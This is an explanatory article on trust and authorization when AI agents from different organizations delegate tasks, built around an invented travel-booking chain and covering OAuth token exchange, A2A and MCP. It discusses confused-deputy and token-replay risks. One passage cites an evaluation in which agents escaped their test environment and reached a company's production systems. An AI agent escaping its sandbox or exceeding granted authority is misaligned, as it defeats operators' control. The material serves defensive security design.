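# Trust and authority when AI agents call agents run by other organizations

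## What happens when one organization's agent calls another's

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work out the steps of a task and then carries them out through other systems, for instance by searching a database, sending a message or paying a bill. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a body that develops login standards), distinguishes agents, which act on decisions their models make as they run, from chatbots, which only produce text. Agents at first worked mostly with the systems of the company that ran them. Increasingly, one company's agent hands part of a job to another company's agent, which may call a third. Each company whose agent is called then has to decide whether to act on a request from software it does not control, on behalf of a person it may never have dealt with.

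### Dana's trip

In an invented example, Dana works for a company named Alder and tells its agent to book a business trip, with three limits. The agent may spend at most 1,200 euros, buy only refundable fares, and give her passport number only to the airline. Alder's agent passes the job to the agent of Birch, a travel agency. Birch's agent sends a booking request to the agent of Cedar, an airline, which issues the ticket.

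Birch and Cedar have an existing business arrangement that lets Birch book up to 10,000 euros of travel at Cedar and change any booking it has made for any client. Permissions like these, which Birch holds in its own right no matter who asks it to act, are its *standing authority*.

Suppose Birch's agent finds a non-refundable seat for 1,450 euros and requests it. The purchase breaks two of Dana's limits and none of Birch's. If Cedar checks only what Birch may do, it will issue the ticket. This can happen without any dishonesty. Alder's agent may have summarized Dana's instructions badly, or Birch's agent may have treated the 1,200-euro limit as a preference. The passport limit can fail even before Cedar's agent receives anything, because the number has to pass through Birch to get from Alder to Cedar, and Birch could leak it.

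Dana is the *originating user*, and Alder is the *originating organization*, which first vouches for her. Cedar is a *receiving organization*, which gets a request from outside and must decide whether to act on it. Birch is also one when Alder's agent calls it. The *delegation chain* is the ordered series of grants from Dana to Alder's agent and on to Birch's. Each of Dana's three limits is an *upstream restriction*, set early in the chain and meant to bind later agents.

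### Tokens, scopes and trust domains

Before it calls anyone outside, Alder's agent reads Dana's calendar and checks her department's travel budget. Both systems belong to Alder. The crudest way to give the agent access would be to give it Dana's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind "allow this app" screens on the web, lists the problems with sharing passwords this way. The application has to store the password. It gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot limit that access to part of her data or to a set period. She can revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which also locks out all the others.

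OAuth puts a service called the *authorization server* in between. It checks Dana's identity, obtains her approval, and issues the agent an *access token*, a string that stands for certain permissions and expires after a set time. The calendar accepts the token, so the agent never sees her password.

A named permission in a token is a *scope*. Dana's token might contain a scope for reading the calendar but none for deleting entries. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a later standard for trading one token for another, leaves scope values and their meanings to each service. A scope named "book" could permit holding a seat at Birch but charging a card at Cedar. A token also has an *audience*, the party the server issued it for. The budget system should refuse the agent's calendar token, even if it is valid elsewhere.

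The calendar must also tell real tokens from forgeries. One common method is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Alder's administrators have installed the authorization server's public key in the calendar. That key is a *trust anchor*, meaning that the calendar accepts it without further proof and relies on it to verify every token.

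A *trust domain* is the set of systems under one administration that accept the same issuer of identities and permissions. Alder, Birch and Cedar are separate trust domains, each with its own authorization server and its own anchors. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) defines the term by shared policy and governance. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It adds that sharing a domain does not give agents unlimited trust in one another. Alder's budget system, for example, still checks each request from Alder's own agent.

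### Acting for Dana and appearing to be Dana

*Authentication* establishes who is calling, and *authorization* determines what the caller may do. When Birch's agent connects to Cedar and presents Birch's credentials, Cedar has authenticated Birch but has learned nothing yet about Dana. A chain of agents can easily have authentication without authorization. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, points out that every agent in a chain can prove its identity and still carry out something that no human authorized.

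Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can act for a person, *impersonation* and *delegation*. Under impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the person. If Alder's agent signs in to Cedar's website with Dana's password and books a flight, Cedar's records show that Dana booked it. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the token typically identifies both Dana, whose rights are being used, and the agent using them. Cedar's records then show that Alder's agent booked the flight for Dana.

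Jones and colleagues point out that even a token that lets an agent impersonate a user can be narrow in scope, short-lived or valid for only one use. But impersonation removes the record of who acted, and South reports that many systems today log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. For an airline, losing that record can matter legally. United (2026) warned customers that sharing account credentials with AI assistants could lead to unintended purchases or spent miles, and noted that flight check-in requires a human to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. An agent that appears to be the passenger can submit that acknowledgment without any human having read the question.

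In Dana's case, Birch's agent could also act on Birch's own behalf. Jones and colleagues note that a party doing this is neither delegating nor impersonating, and Hardt's framework allows an application to present its own credentials and receive access that it arranged in advance. Birch's standing authority fits this description. If Birch's agent uses it, the token identifies Birch, and Dana appears only as a passenger name in the booking. This is a legitimate transaction between Cedar and a known business partner on agreed terms, but nothing in it connects the ticket to what Dana permitted.

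### What changes at the boundary

If Alder ran all three agents, one login system would identify Dana and every agent. One permission list would record that this trip may cost 1,200 euros, one log would show each step, and one administrator could stop an agent that misbehaved. South considers existing OAuth methods sound in that setting, at least when the user is present and the agent acts immediately, but finds that they may fall short when a task crosses between domains.

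Alder, Birch and Cedar have no shared login system. Cedar has no access to Alder's staff directory, and Alder's signing key is not among Cedar's trust anchors, so Cedar has no basis for trusting a token signed by Alder's authorization server. This fits King and colleagues' definition of a domain boundary as a line across which neither side assumes that the other's credentials or policies are valid.

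There is no shared permission list either. Dana's limits are stored in Alder's systems, while Cedar's systems contain an entry for Birch with a ceiling of 10,000 euros. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, another unfinished draft submitted to the IETF, stresses that in the general case the two organizations have no prior agreement that covers the interaction. Alder and Cedar have signed nothing with each other and are connected through Birch.

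The log also breaks where a request passes from one organization to another. Alder's log ends with a request to Birch, and Cedar's begins with a request from Birch. Reece observes that no single organization sees the whole chain. The O'Reilly article describes audit trails that fragment this way even inside one company, when four agents and two protocols contribute to a single customer message. When the agents belong to separate companies, each company can also refuse to show the others its records.

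No administrator has power over all three organizations. If Dana cancels the trip during the booking, Alder can switch off its own agent at once but cannot withdraw a permission that Birch holds at Cedar.

South gives a simpler case, in which a financial adviser's agent collects a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single *identity provider*, the service that authenticates an organization's users and asserts who they are, can cover all three organizations, and the agent has to prove to the investment platform that authority from the bank's side is genuine. That agent contacts each organization directly, whereas Alder's agent never contacts Cedar, so everything Cedar learns about Dana comes through Birch.

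### The questions Cedar faces

Cedar has to determine who is calling, on whose behalf, what that person allowed, which limits still apply, and who is responsible for any mistake. Reece breaks the decision into similar questions and derives formal requirements from them.

The caller's identity is the easiest part to verify, because Cedar already has a relationship with Birch. But a valid credential doesn't show whether Birch's agent chose this flight or passed on a choice that Alder's agent had made.

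It is harder to establish whom the agent is acting for, because a passenger's name on a booking doesn't prove that the passenger asked for what the agent is requesting. Reece separates two checks: whether the agent may perform this class of action, and whether the person behind the request is entitled to the particular thing it affects. Suppose another of Birch's clients gets Birch's agent to request a change to Dana's flight. The request passes the first check because Birch may change any of its bookings, but it fails the second because the flight is Dana's. A receiving organization that makes only the first check is vulnerable to the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own authority for someone not entitled to the result.

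There may be no exact record of what Dana allowed. Older software took clicks and form entries, and South describes each as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent works from free text, forwarded emails or a voice recording, and has to infer how far its authority goes. Dana's sentence about refundable fares passes through one model at Alder and another at Birch before reaching Cedar, and either model may reword it.

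It can also be unclear which limits apply to a request. In *Seeking Value*, an article from a video series presented by the technology services company Cognizant, Mills (2026) remarks that a request to book "within company policy" leaves open whose policy applies. For Dana's trip, the candidates include Alder's travel rules, her own three limits, Birch's terms with Cedar and Cedar's fare conditions. Even a clear limit can become ambiguous when circumstances change after booking. Mills reports that Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel technology company Travelport, named disruptions such as delayed and rerouted flights as the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. If Cedar cancels Dana's flight and the only replacement costs 1,300 euros, her ceiling of 1,200 could mean that Birch's agent must not rebook, or it could have applied only to the original purchase. It is also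 unclear why the ceiling should bind Cedar, whose customer is Birch, when the two companies never agreed on it.

The mistake with the 1,450-euro ticket may have happened because Alder's agent left out the limit, Birch's ignored it, or Cedar's never received it. Each company could produce a log in which its own step looks correct, but somebody still has to pay for the nonrefundable ticket.

Cedar could check only who is calling. The O'Reilly article sketches such an arrangement, in which a payer's agent instructs a bookkeeper's agent, which instructs a banking agent. The banking agent has to know only that the request came from an authorized bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper's agent only that it came from an authorized payer. This is *transitive trust*, which means accepting a party one does not know because a trusted party vouches for it. It saves Cedar a great deal of work, but it makes Dana's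 protection depend entirely on Birch, whose own permissions at Cedar allow more than eight times the sum she approved.

### Why the question became practical in 2025 and 2026

Connecting two companies' agents used to take custom code for each pair, which gave the companies a chance to discuss what each would accept. In April 2025 Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for one agent to give tasks to another. Under A2A, an agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents can read it and send work without a human arranging the handoff, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains. The foundation took over the project in August 2026.

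The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations supported A2A in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. An organization can support the protocol without using it, but some companies already use it to connect with each other's systems. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Tencent's messaging app WeChat is among the first major apps to connect over A2A with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so people can start a message or a call through their phone's assistant.

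When Google donated A2A, a protocol for connecting agents, to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, it listed delegated agent authority among the topics that still needed standards. Engineers at the data company Eon encountered this gap after putting three of their agents behind the protocol. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A did not carry the identity of the person making the request, but that they would choose it again.

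Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project at the US standards agency NIST to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counted more than 600 formal responses.

On November 12, 2026, Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller companies announced that an AI agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), this was a demonstration, not a public service, and the traveler approved the exact booking and price before the payment. A day earlier, United Airlines had announced that it would restrict unauthorized third-party personal agents, both on its own platforms and where they reach it through travel agencies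 and aggregators. Dana's request reaches Cedar by the second route. To enforce such a rule there, an airline has to find out whether a travel agency's booking began with a person at a desk or with a customer's AI assistant.

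## What an agent-to-agent request says about the caller and the user

When Alder's agent hands Dana's trip to Birch's agent, Birch learns about the job from a web request in a format set by A2A. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), dates version 1.0 to March 12, 2026. The format has a place for the caller's credentials and the job, but no standard field for the person the caller is acting for or for that person's limits.

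### One exchange between Alder and Birch

In A2A, the agent that sends a request is the *client* and the agent that receives it is the *server*. Here Alder's agent is the client. When Birch's agent later calls Cedar's, Birch's agent becomes the client.

Alder's agent first fetches Birch's *Agent Card*, the file that describes an A2A agent's skills, address and login requirements. Birch publishes the card at a fixed location on its web domain, where anyone can read it without logging in. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every card to contain a name, a version and a list of skills, but makes the publisher's name, the login requirements and a digital signature optional. If Birch signs its card, Alder can check that nobody has altered it since.

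The card's *security schemes* are the kinds of credential Birch accepts. A2A allows five: an API key (a fixed secret string), a standard web login such as a token in the request header, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (a login layer built on OAuth), and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they open the encrypted connection.

Suppose Birch's card requires an OAuth token from Birch's authorization server. A2A does not cover how Alder's agent gets the token, which happens *out of band*, the protocol's term for a channel outside the A2A exchange. The method determines whom the token identifies. In OAuth's *client credentials* flow, Alder's agent presents its own credentials, and the token identifies only the agent. In the *authorization code* flow, Dana signs in at Birch and approves the access, so the token can identify her too. *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart*, an analysis by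 the developer kt, recommends client credentials where no human is involved and authorization code where a person delegates. If Dana has no account at Birch, only the client credentials flow will work without further arrangements.

Alder's agent then sends its message. It puts the token in the HTTP header, which carries information about the web request itself, and the job in the body: "Book Dana a refundable flight for up to 1,200 euros." The body also labels the sender's role as "user", but this only means that the message travels from client to server. The label would be the same even if no human had asked for anything.

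Birch's server can reply with a *task*, a record with its own identifier and a status that changes as the work proceeds. If Birch's agent needs the departure city, it pauses the task and asks. When the agent finishes the booking, it marks the task as completed and attaches the itinerary.

The request leaves several of Birch's questions open:

| What Birch needs to know | What an A2A v1.0 request contains |
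|---|---|
| Which client is calling | A credential in the HTTP header |
| Whom the client is acting for | No field, though the credential may identify a user |
| What the client wants | Text, files or structured data, in any form |
| Which of Birch's skills the client wants to use | No field; Birch's agent infers it from the message |
| Which limits the user set | No field; the client can mention them in the text |
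| Which earlier work the request continues | Optional task and context identifiers |

A2A messages have an optional metadata field for custom data. Alder's agent could write Dana's 1,200-euro ceiling there, but A2A defines no label for a spending limit, and Birch has no reason to program its software to look for one. The "tenant" field is only a routing label that the client copies from the server's card, and it doesn't identify the customer's organization.

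The token may not supply this missing information either. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for an A2A service that Google runs, lists the same two broad scopes as accepted for both creating and deleting a task's notification settings. Such a scope shows that the caller may use the service, but it shows nothing about the job a person gave the caller.

### Why the message leaves identity out

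A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, a guide to an earlier version of the protocol, explains that message bodies deliberately omit user and client identity, which the HTTP layer establishes instead. The aim was to treat agents like any other business application so that companies could keep their existing security systems.

kt gives three reasons for this design. Anyone can write "acting for Dana" in a message body, whereas a token in the header can carry its issuer's signature. Companies also already run gateways that check headers, and those gateways do not have to understand the message. And with identity in only one place, a request cannot contain two conflicting answers.

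When Birch's agent then calls Cedar, it sends a new request with Birch's own credential in the header. Even if Alder's token identified Dana to Birch, nothing in A2A carries that identity into the request to Cedar. Eon's engineers reported this gap, which other standards, such as token exchange, have to fill.

### What A2A requires of the server

Birch's server must authenticate every request and check that the caller is allowed to perform each operation. Another of Birch's clients must not be able to read Dana's itinerary, even if it learns the identifier of her task. The A2A Protocol specification also forbids servers to reveal that a task exists to a caller who isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise an outsider could find out which identifiers were real by trying them one by one.

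The specification lets each server decide who is entitled to what. Birch may base its decision on the user, the organization, the OAuth scope, the skill requested or the action attempted during a task. This freedom is hard to avoid, since a travel agency and a hospital need different rules.

Checking permissions skill by skill is hard because the request does not name a skill. Birch's card can list the scope required for the "change booking" skill, but Birch's agent has to work out from the text that Alder wants a booking changed before any software can check for that scope. If a language model makes that judgment, a misleading message can affect which permission the server checks.

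### Pausing a task to get authorization

Sometimes an agent discovers partway through a job that it needs a permission it does not have. A2A v1.0 has a task status for this, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. Suppose Cedar will not let its agent sell a ticket to another company's agent until the traveler approves the fare. The request for approval then travels back along the chain:

1. Cedar's agent pauses its task for Birch, sets this status and attaches a message explaining that it needs Dana's approval for a refundable fare of 1,150 euros.
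2. Birch's agent can refuse, try to negotiate or find someone who can approve. It has no direct contact with Dana, so it pauses its own task for Alder in the same way.
3. Alder's agent sees the paused task and asks Dana.
4. Dana approves on a secure page that Cedar runs, and Cedar's authorization server gives Cedar's agent a credential that represents her approval.
5. Cedar's agent resumes work. It does not have to wait for a message from Birch, so Birch's agent has to watch for updates or it may not notice that the task has restarted.

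This lets Cedar reach a person it has no relationship with. But the explanation can change on the way, because each agent writes its own message when it pauses its task. If Birch's agent drops the word "refundable" or misstates the price, Dana could be asked about something different from what Cedar will sell. In this example, Cedar's page protects her because it shows her the fare directly.

The approval itself should not travel back through the chain, because a credential sent inside A2A messages would pass through Alder's and Birch's agents, and either could copy or use it. The specification therefore makes out-of-band delivery the default and allows delivery inside messages only if the parties have agreed on it. It then recommends encrypting sensitive credentials and making them usable only by the agent that asked. Delivery inside messages does occur in practice. For example, MuleSoft,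 which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a gateway policy that checks the A2A message for a second access token.

It is less clear what Dana's approval allows. The specification's working draft covers this in section 7.6.4, quoted in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* by AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents. According to the draft, A2A does not define the scope, representation, validity or revocation of an approval. So A2A does not specify whether Dana's approval covers a 40-euro seat reservation, what form it takes, whether it expires tonight, or how she could withdraw it.

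Under the draft, an agent must not treat the pause as permission or assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. If the 1,150-euro fare sells out and Birch's agent asks for another flight, Cedar's agent needs a further basis for proceeding. The agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension can provide one by defining the approval more broadly.

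DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes an extension that specifies a format for the approval request. The extension uses *verifiable credentials*, signed digital statements that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. The paused task contains a structured request for a particular credential. The client can forward the request to a wallet app on the user's phone, or the agent can answer from its own wallet.

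DSR argues that ordinary OAuth tokens show what an agent may access but do not easily prove its qualifications. In DSR's example, an airline's agent accepts a booking agent because a travel association has issued it a credential, even though the airline has never registered that agent. The airline still has to decide whether to trust the association. A credential proving that Birch is a licensed agency would not show Cedar how much Dana agreed to spend.

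### How MCP treats tokens and clients

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is an open standard that agents use to call tools and data sources. Its authorization rules are stricter about tokens than A2A's. Suppose Birch also offers a fare-search tool through MCP. When Alder's agent requests a token, it must name the fare-search server as the intended recipient. An authorization server that supports this feature ties the token to that recipient, and the fare-search server must reject any token issued for a different server. A2A has no equivalent rule and leaves such checks to the login method that the server chooses.

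MCP also bans *token passthrough*. If Birch's tool needs data from Cedar, it must not forward the token it received from Alder's agent. According to Zuplo, which sells software for managing such connections, a server must not accept tokens meant for others or send a client's token onward. Without these rules, any service that received a token could reuse it elsewhere, and Cedar might log a request from Birch as coming from Alder.

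But the ban also removes the simplest way for Birch to show Cedar whom it is acting for. Birch has to get a separate token for Cedar, and if it uses its own credentials to get one, the token will not identify Dana.

Birch's authorization server also needs a way to recognize Alder's agent. In the usual procedure, as AGNTCY describes it, someone registers the client at the partner's authorization server, exchanges a secret, and then maintains both the registration and the secret. Each combination of agent and partner needs its own registration, so a company with five agents and forty partners would need 200. *Dynamic client registration* automates the first step by letting software register itself.

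The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates dynamic registration in favor of *Client ID Metadata Documents*, a draft internet standard. The client's identifier is a web address on Alder's domain, where Alder publishes a file listing the agent's name and public keys. Birch's authorization server fetches the file, and the agent proves that it holds the matching private key. Nobody has to register the agent or share a secret beforehand. Model Context Protocol (2025) already recommended these documents, but WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that most published guides do not yet reflect the deprecation. The method ties the agent to Alder's domain, but Birch must still decide whether to do business with Alder, and the file contains nothing about Dana.

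An MCP client starts with a small set of scopes and requests more during a job as it needs them, a process called *step-up authorization*. The Agentic AI Foundation says clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they request new ones. This prevents a new approval from breaking work already under way, but it also lets an agent's permissions grow over a long job.

A2A is stricter than MCP in at least one respect, because it requires a server to check who is asking about a task. MCP's new Tasks extension lets a client come back later for the result of a long-running job. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* reports that the extension's published rules do not require this check. The proposal behind the extension had included the requirement, but the final text left it out.

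### Naming the operation and limiting authority to a task

An MCP request includes the name of the tool it calls, which AGNTCY uses for what it calls *task-based access control*. Administrators write rules that list the tools an agent may use, and can require human approval for some of them. Birch could allow Alder's agent to call a tool that holds seats but require human approval for one that buys tickets. The system checks the rules at every call, so a rule change can take effect immediately instead of when a token expires.

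Despite their name, these rules limit what an agent may do regardless of its task. They also cannot match an A2A message that reads "please sort out Dana's trip", because the message names no tool or skill.

AGNTCY therefore proposes an A2A extension in which the client declares the operation it wants. Alder's agent would add a declaration to its message listing the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve, such as holding one seat on a particular flight. Birch could check the declaration against its rules before starting. If Birch's agent then concluded that the message text was actually a request for a purchase, it would reject the message or pause the task for authorization.

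Under the proposal, a declaration may only narrow what the client could already do. The client writes the declaration, so Birch has no more reason to believe it than any other text in the message. If declarations could add permissions, Alder's agent could declare that it may change other customers' bookings, and Birch would let it. Because declarations can only narrow permissions, a false one restricts only the agent that made it.

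Narrowing works only if the server takes part. By default, an A2A server ignores an extension it does not support and processes the request anyway. Only the server can mark an extension as mandatory, so Alder's agent cannot force Birch to respect a declaration. But it can read Birch's card first and refuse to send the job if the card does not list the extension.

A second proposal, from AGNTCY, would fill the gap left by section 7.6.4. It sketches a signed authorization that names the user, the chain of agents, the task, the permitted action and its target, and an expiry time. The authorization would be tied to a cryptographic key, so a stolen copy would be useless without that key. For Dana, it could permit Cedar's agent to sell one named fare within one task. It could not enforce her wider aim of getting to a meeting cheaply, because a server cannot check a purchase against a goal written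 in prose. AGNTCY does not yet issue such authorizations, and the declaration extension is also still a proposal.

AGNTCY argues that authority should be tied to tasks, citing an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents trying to solve a benchmark escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case only partly supports the argument, because the agents escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Narrower permissions could have limited what the agents did with valid credentials, but they do not stop an agent that gets around the permission system.

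### Should authorization stay outside the protocol?

Companies already have authorization servers, gateways and staff who know how to run them, and a new permission system inside A2A would duplicate all of this. The draft *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) takes this view and applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. Keeping authorization separate also lets security methods improve without a new version of A2A.

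kt accepts that reasoning but warns that every optional safeguard is one an operator may leave out. Card signatures are optional. A plain bearer token works for anyone who steals it, unless the operator adds a method that ties it to the client's key. kt also describes a tool that puts a coding agent behind an A2A server, with a setting that turns off human confirmation. An operator who uses that setting and forgets to require a login lets anyone who can reach the server run commands on the machine.

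Some evidence suggests that operators are leaving such gaps. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026), another internet draft, cites industry reports and disclosed vulnerabilities as signs that companies connect agents to live systems without consistent identities, limited delegation or a way to revoke access. *AAP* (2026) proposes addressing these gaps with a separate authorization layer that runs alongside A2A and MCP and has its own tokens for identity, permissions and delegation.

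Birch has to keep control of its own policy under any of these designs, and it still could with a shared format for naming the user, stating a limit or returning an approval. The lack of such a format already causes incompatibility. When a task pauses for authorization, DSR's extension sends a request for a verifiable credential, MuleSoft's gateway sends a challenge in its own format, and a2a-rust, a software library for building A2A agents, uses a third format with a web address, a login method and a list of scopes. Alder's agent would need separate code for each, although A2A was meant to spare companies that kind of custom work.

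## Exchanging tokens across organizations with OAuth

A2A relies on other standards to identify the person behind a request. Several OAuth standards do this in the same basic way. A program gives an authorization server one token and receives another suited to the next recipient.

### Trading one token for another

Many of these tokens are *JSON Web Tokens* (JWTs), short lists of *claims* with a digital signature attached. A claim is a statement, such as who issued the token or when it expires. Changing any claim invalidates the signature.

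OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange defines the trade. The program making the request sends a *subject token*, which identifies the person it is acting for. It can add an *actor token*, which identifies the program that will do the acting, and it can name the service where it wants to use the result. Suppose Alder's agent needs to check Dana's travel budget. It sends the token from Dana's login as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. Alder's authorization server might return a token with these claims:

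```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.alder.example",
  "aud": "https://budget.alder.example",
  "sub": "dana@alder.example",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.alder.example" },
  "scope": "budget.read",
  "exp": 1796464860
}
```

The `iss` claim names the issuer, `aud` the audience, and `exp` the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The `sub` (subject) claim identifies Dana, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. Jones and colleagues treat a request without an actor token as a request to impersonate the user. In their example of such a request, the resulting token names only the user.

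The server must also check whether this agent may act for Dana. Her original token can contain a `may_act` claim that names the agent, and the server can compare that name with the program making the request. If the server does not authenticate that program, anyone who steals one of Dana's tokens can exchange it for others.

The budget system may in turn need a figure from Alder's accounting ledger. It exchanges the token it received, and the server can record both programs in the new one:

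```json
{
  "sub": "dana@alder.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://budget.alder.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.alder.example" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, and each level inside it names an earlier one. When the ledger decides whether to grant access, the standard allows it to consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims, such as the user and the scope. Earlier actors are "informational only". If Alder had a rule that no AI agent may cause the ledger to release salary data, the ledger could not enforce it by reading the inner `act`. An investigator could still use that entry later to reconstruct what happened.

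The standard gives no reason for this rule, but it fits the limits of what the token can prove. The server that signed the token wrote the whole history, and the earlier actors added no signatures. Making the history tamper-evident would require more signatures, which the standard does not define.

### Six steps from Alder to Birch

Token exchange alone does not get Alder's agent into Birch, because Birch's services do not accept Alder's tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, address this by adding a second exchange. Alder's server issues a signed *grant*, and Birch's server accepts the grant in return for an access token of its own. For Dana's trip, the process has six steps:

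1. Alder's agent finds the address of Birch's authorization server, either from a file that Birch publishes or from Alder's own settings.
2. The agent sends Dana's token to Alder's authorization server and asks for a grant to use at Birch.
3. Alder's server checks the request against its policy and returns the grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to Birch's authorization server.
5. Birch's server checks the grant, works out which of its users Dana is, and returns an access token.
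6. The agent calls Birch's agent with that access token.

The grant from step 3 might contain these claims, where `iat` is the time of issue:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.alder.example",
  "aud": "https://login.birch.example",
  "sub": "dana@alder.example",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.alder.example" },
  "scope": "trips.book",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796464860
}
```

The access token from step 5 might contain these:

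```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.birch.example",
  "aud": "https://agent.birch.example",
  "sub": "traveler-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.alder.example" },
  "scope": "trips.book",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

Birch's server is now the issuer, so Birch's agent can check the token without Alder's keys. The token identifies Dana as traveler 48213, her identifier in Birch's records. Either server may make that change, and both may rewrite other claims and scopes. If Birch's server cannot identify the subject of a grant, it must refuse the request.

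The `act` claim is optional in these two tokens. The draft's sample request contains a subject token but no actor token. The resulting grant has claims only for the issuer, user, audience, time of issue and expiry time, so on its own it amounts to impersonation.

The draft does not define a claim for Dana's limits either, but it allows one. In one of its examples, a bank sends a payment gateway a claim that sets a transaction limit of $10,000. Alder could send the 1,200-euro ceiling in the same way, as long as Birch's software interprets the claim as Alder intended.

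Steps 3 to 5 work only if Birch's server already trusts Alder's public key and accepts Alder as an issuer of grants. The draft assumes that relationship exists and leaves the two organizations to set it up.

The method is close to becoming a formal internet standard. Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports that the IETF's steering group approved it during the summer. On August 21, 2026, the IETF's page for the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues showed it in the queue for publication as an RFC, a finished IETF document, still waiting for its first editor. The IETF review record lists existing implementations in the open-source login server Keycloak and by the identity companies Ping Identity, Okta and Auth0.

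### Limiting misuse of the grant

Alder's grant is a bearer credential, so a thief could try to use it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues allow a grant to name several audiences but recommend only one. If Alder's grant named both Birch's and Cedar's authorization servers, Birch's server could present the grant it received from Alder's agent to Cedar's server. If the grant names only Birch's server, Cedar's server has to reject it. The audience check also stops a client from passing off an ordinary access token as a grant.

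A similar concern applies to *refresh tokens*, longer-lived credentials that a program can use to get new access tokens. The draft advises Birch's server not to issue them in this process. If it did, the agent could keep getting new access tokens from Birch even after Dana logged out or Alder withdrew her permission to travel. Without a refresh token, the agent has to return to Alder's server for a new grant once the old one expires, and Alder can refuse.

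This does not cut off access immediately, because Birch's current access token remains valid until it expires. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange does not create a tight link between the old token and the new one. If Alder revokes Dana's original token, Birch will not know unless the two companies have built a way to communicate the revocation.

An attacker who copies a grant could also *replay* it, meaning present it again to get a token of their own. Birch's server can limit this by accepting only short-lived grants (the one in the draft's example expires after 60 seconds), accepting each grant only once, and requiring the client to authenticate. Alder's server can also check that the agent asking for a grant is entitled to use Dana's token. Otherwise, someone who stole a token inside Alder could use it to get into Birch as well.

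*Key binding* protects the access token itself. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. When it asks Birch's server for an access token, it signs a short message to prove that it holds the private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's `cnf` (confirmation) claim. Birch's agent accepts the token only with a fresh signature made with the private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. OAuth's method for making these signatures is *DPoP*, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession.

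Binding is harder when Alder's authorization server collects the access token on the agent's behalf. Alder might arrange this if its agents cannot reach Birch's server directly, or if Birch cannot manage accounts for outside clients. Alder's server does not have the agent's private key, so it cannot sign for the agent. The draft's solution has three stages:

1. Alder's server verifies that the agent holds the private key.
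2. It puts the public key's details into the grant, in a claim named `requested_cnf`.
3. Birch's server copies them into the access token's `cnf` claim, and the agent signs its own calls to Birch from then on.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that bearer tokens remain the most widely deployed kind. Key binding also protects only against token theft, so an agent that has misread Dana's instructions can still sign its requests.

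### From Birch to Cedar

To cross a second boundary, the organizations repeat the process. Birch's agent now acts as the client. It sends the access token it received to Birch's authorization server, obtains a grant for Cedar, and trades that grant for a Cedar access token. The grant might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.birch.example",
  "aud": "https://login.cedar.example",
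  "sub": "dana@alder.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.birch.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.alder.example" }
  },
  "scope": "tickets.buy",
  "iat": 1796464920,
  "exp": 1796464980
}
```

Cedar learns more from this than from a request made under Birch's standing authority. It can verify that Birch's server issued the grant for Cedar within the last minute. It also has Birch's signed statement that its agent is acting for Dana, and Birch could not easily disown that statement later. If another of Birch's clients tries to change Dana's flight, the request should carry that client's name instead of hers, which helps Cedar avoid the confused deputy problem.

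All of this depends on Birch, because Alder signed nothing in the grant. Alder's own grant was addressed to Birch's server, which replaced it with a Birch token. Cedar would receive the same claims whether Dana had asked for exactly this ticket or Birch's agent had misread her request and chosen the 1,450-euro seat. An intruder with Birch's stolen signing key could also produce them, even if Dana had never asked for a trip. A spending limit in the grant would have the same weakness, because each server may change claims. Birch's server could raise the limit from 1,200 to 1,500 euros, and the signature would still verify.

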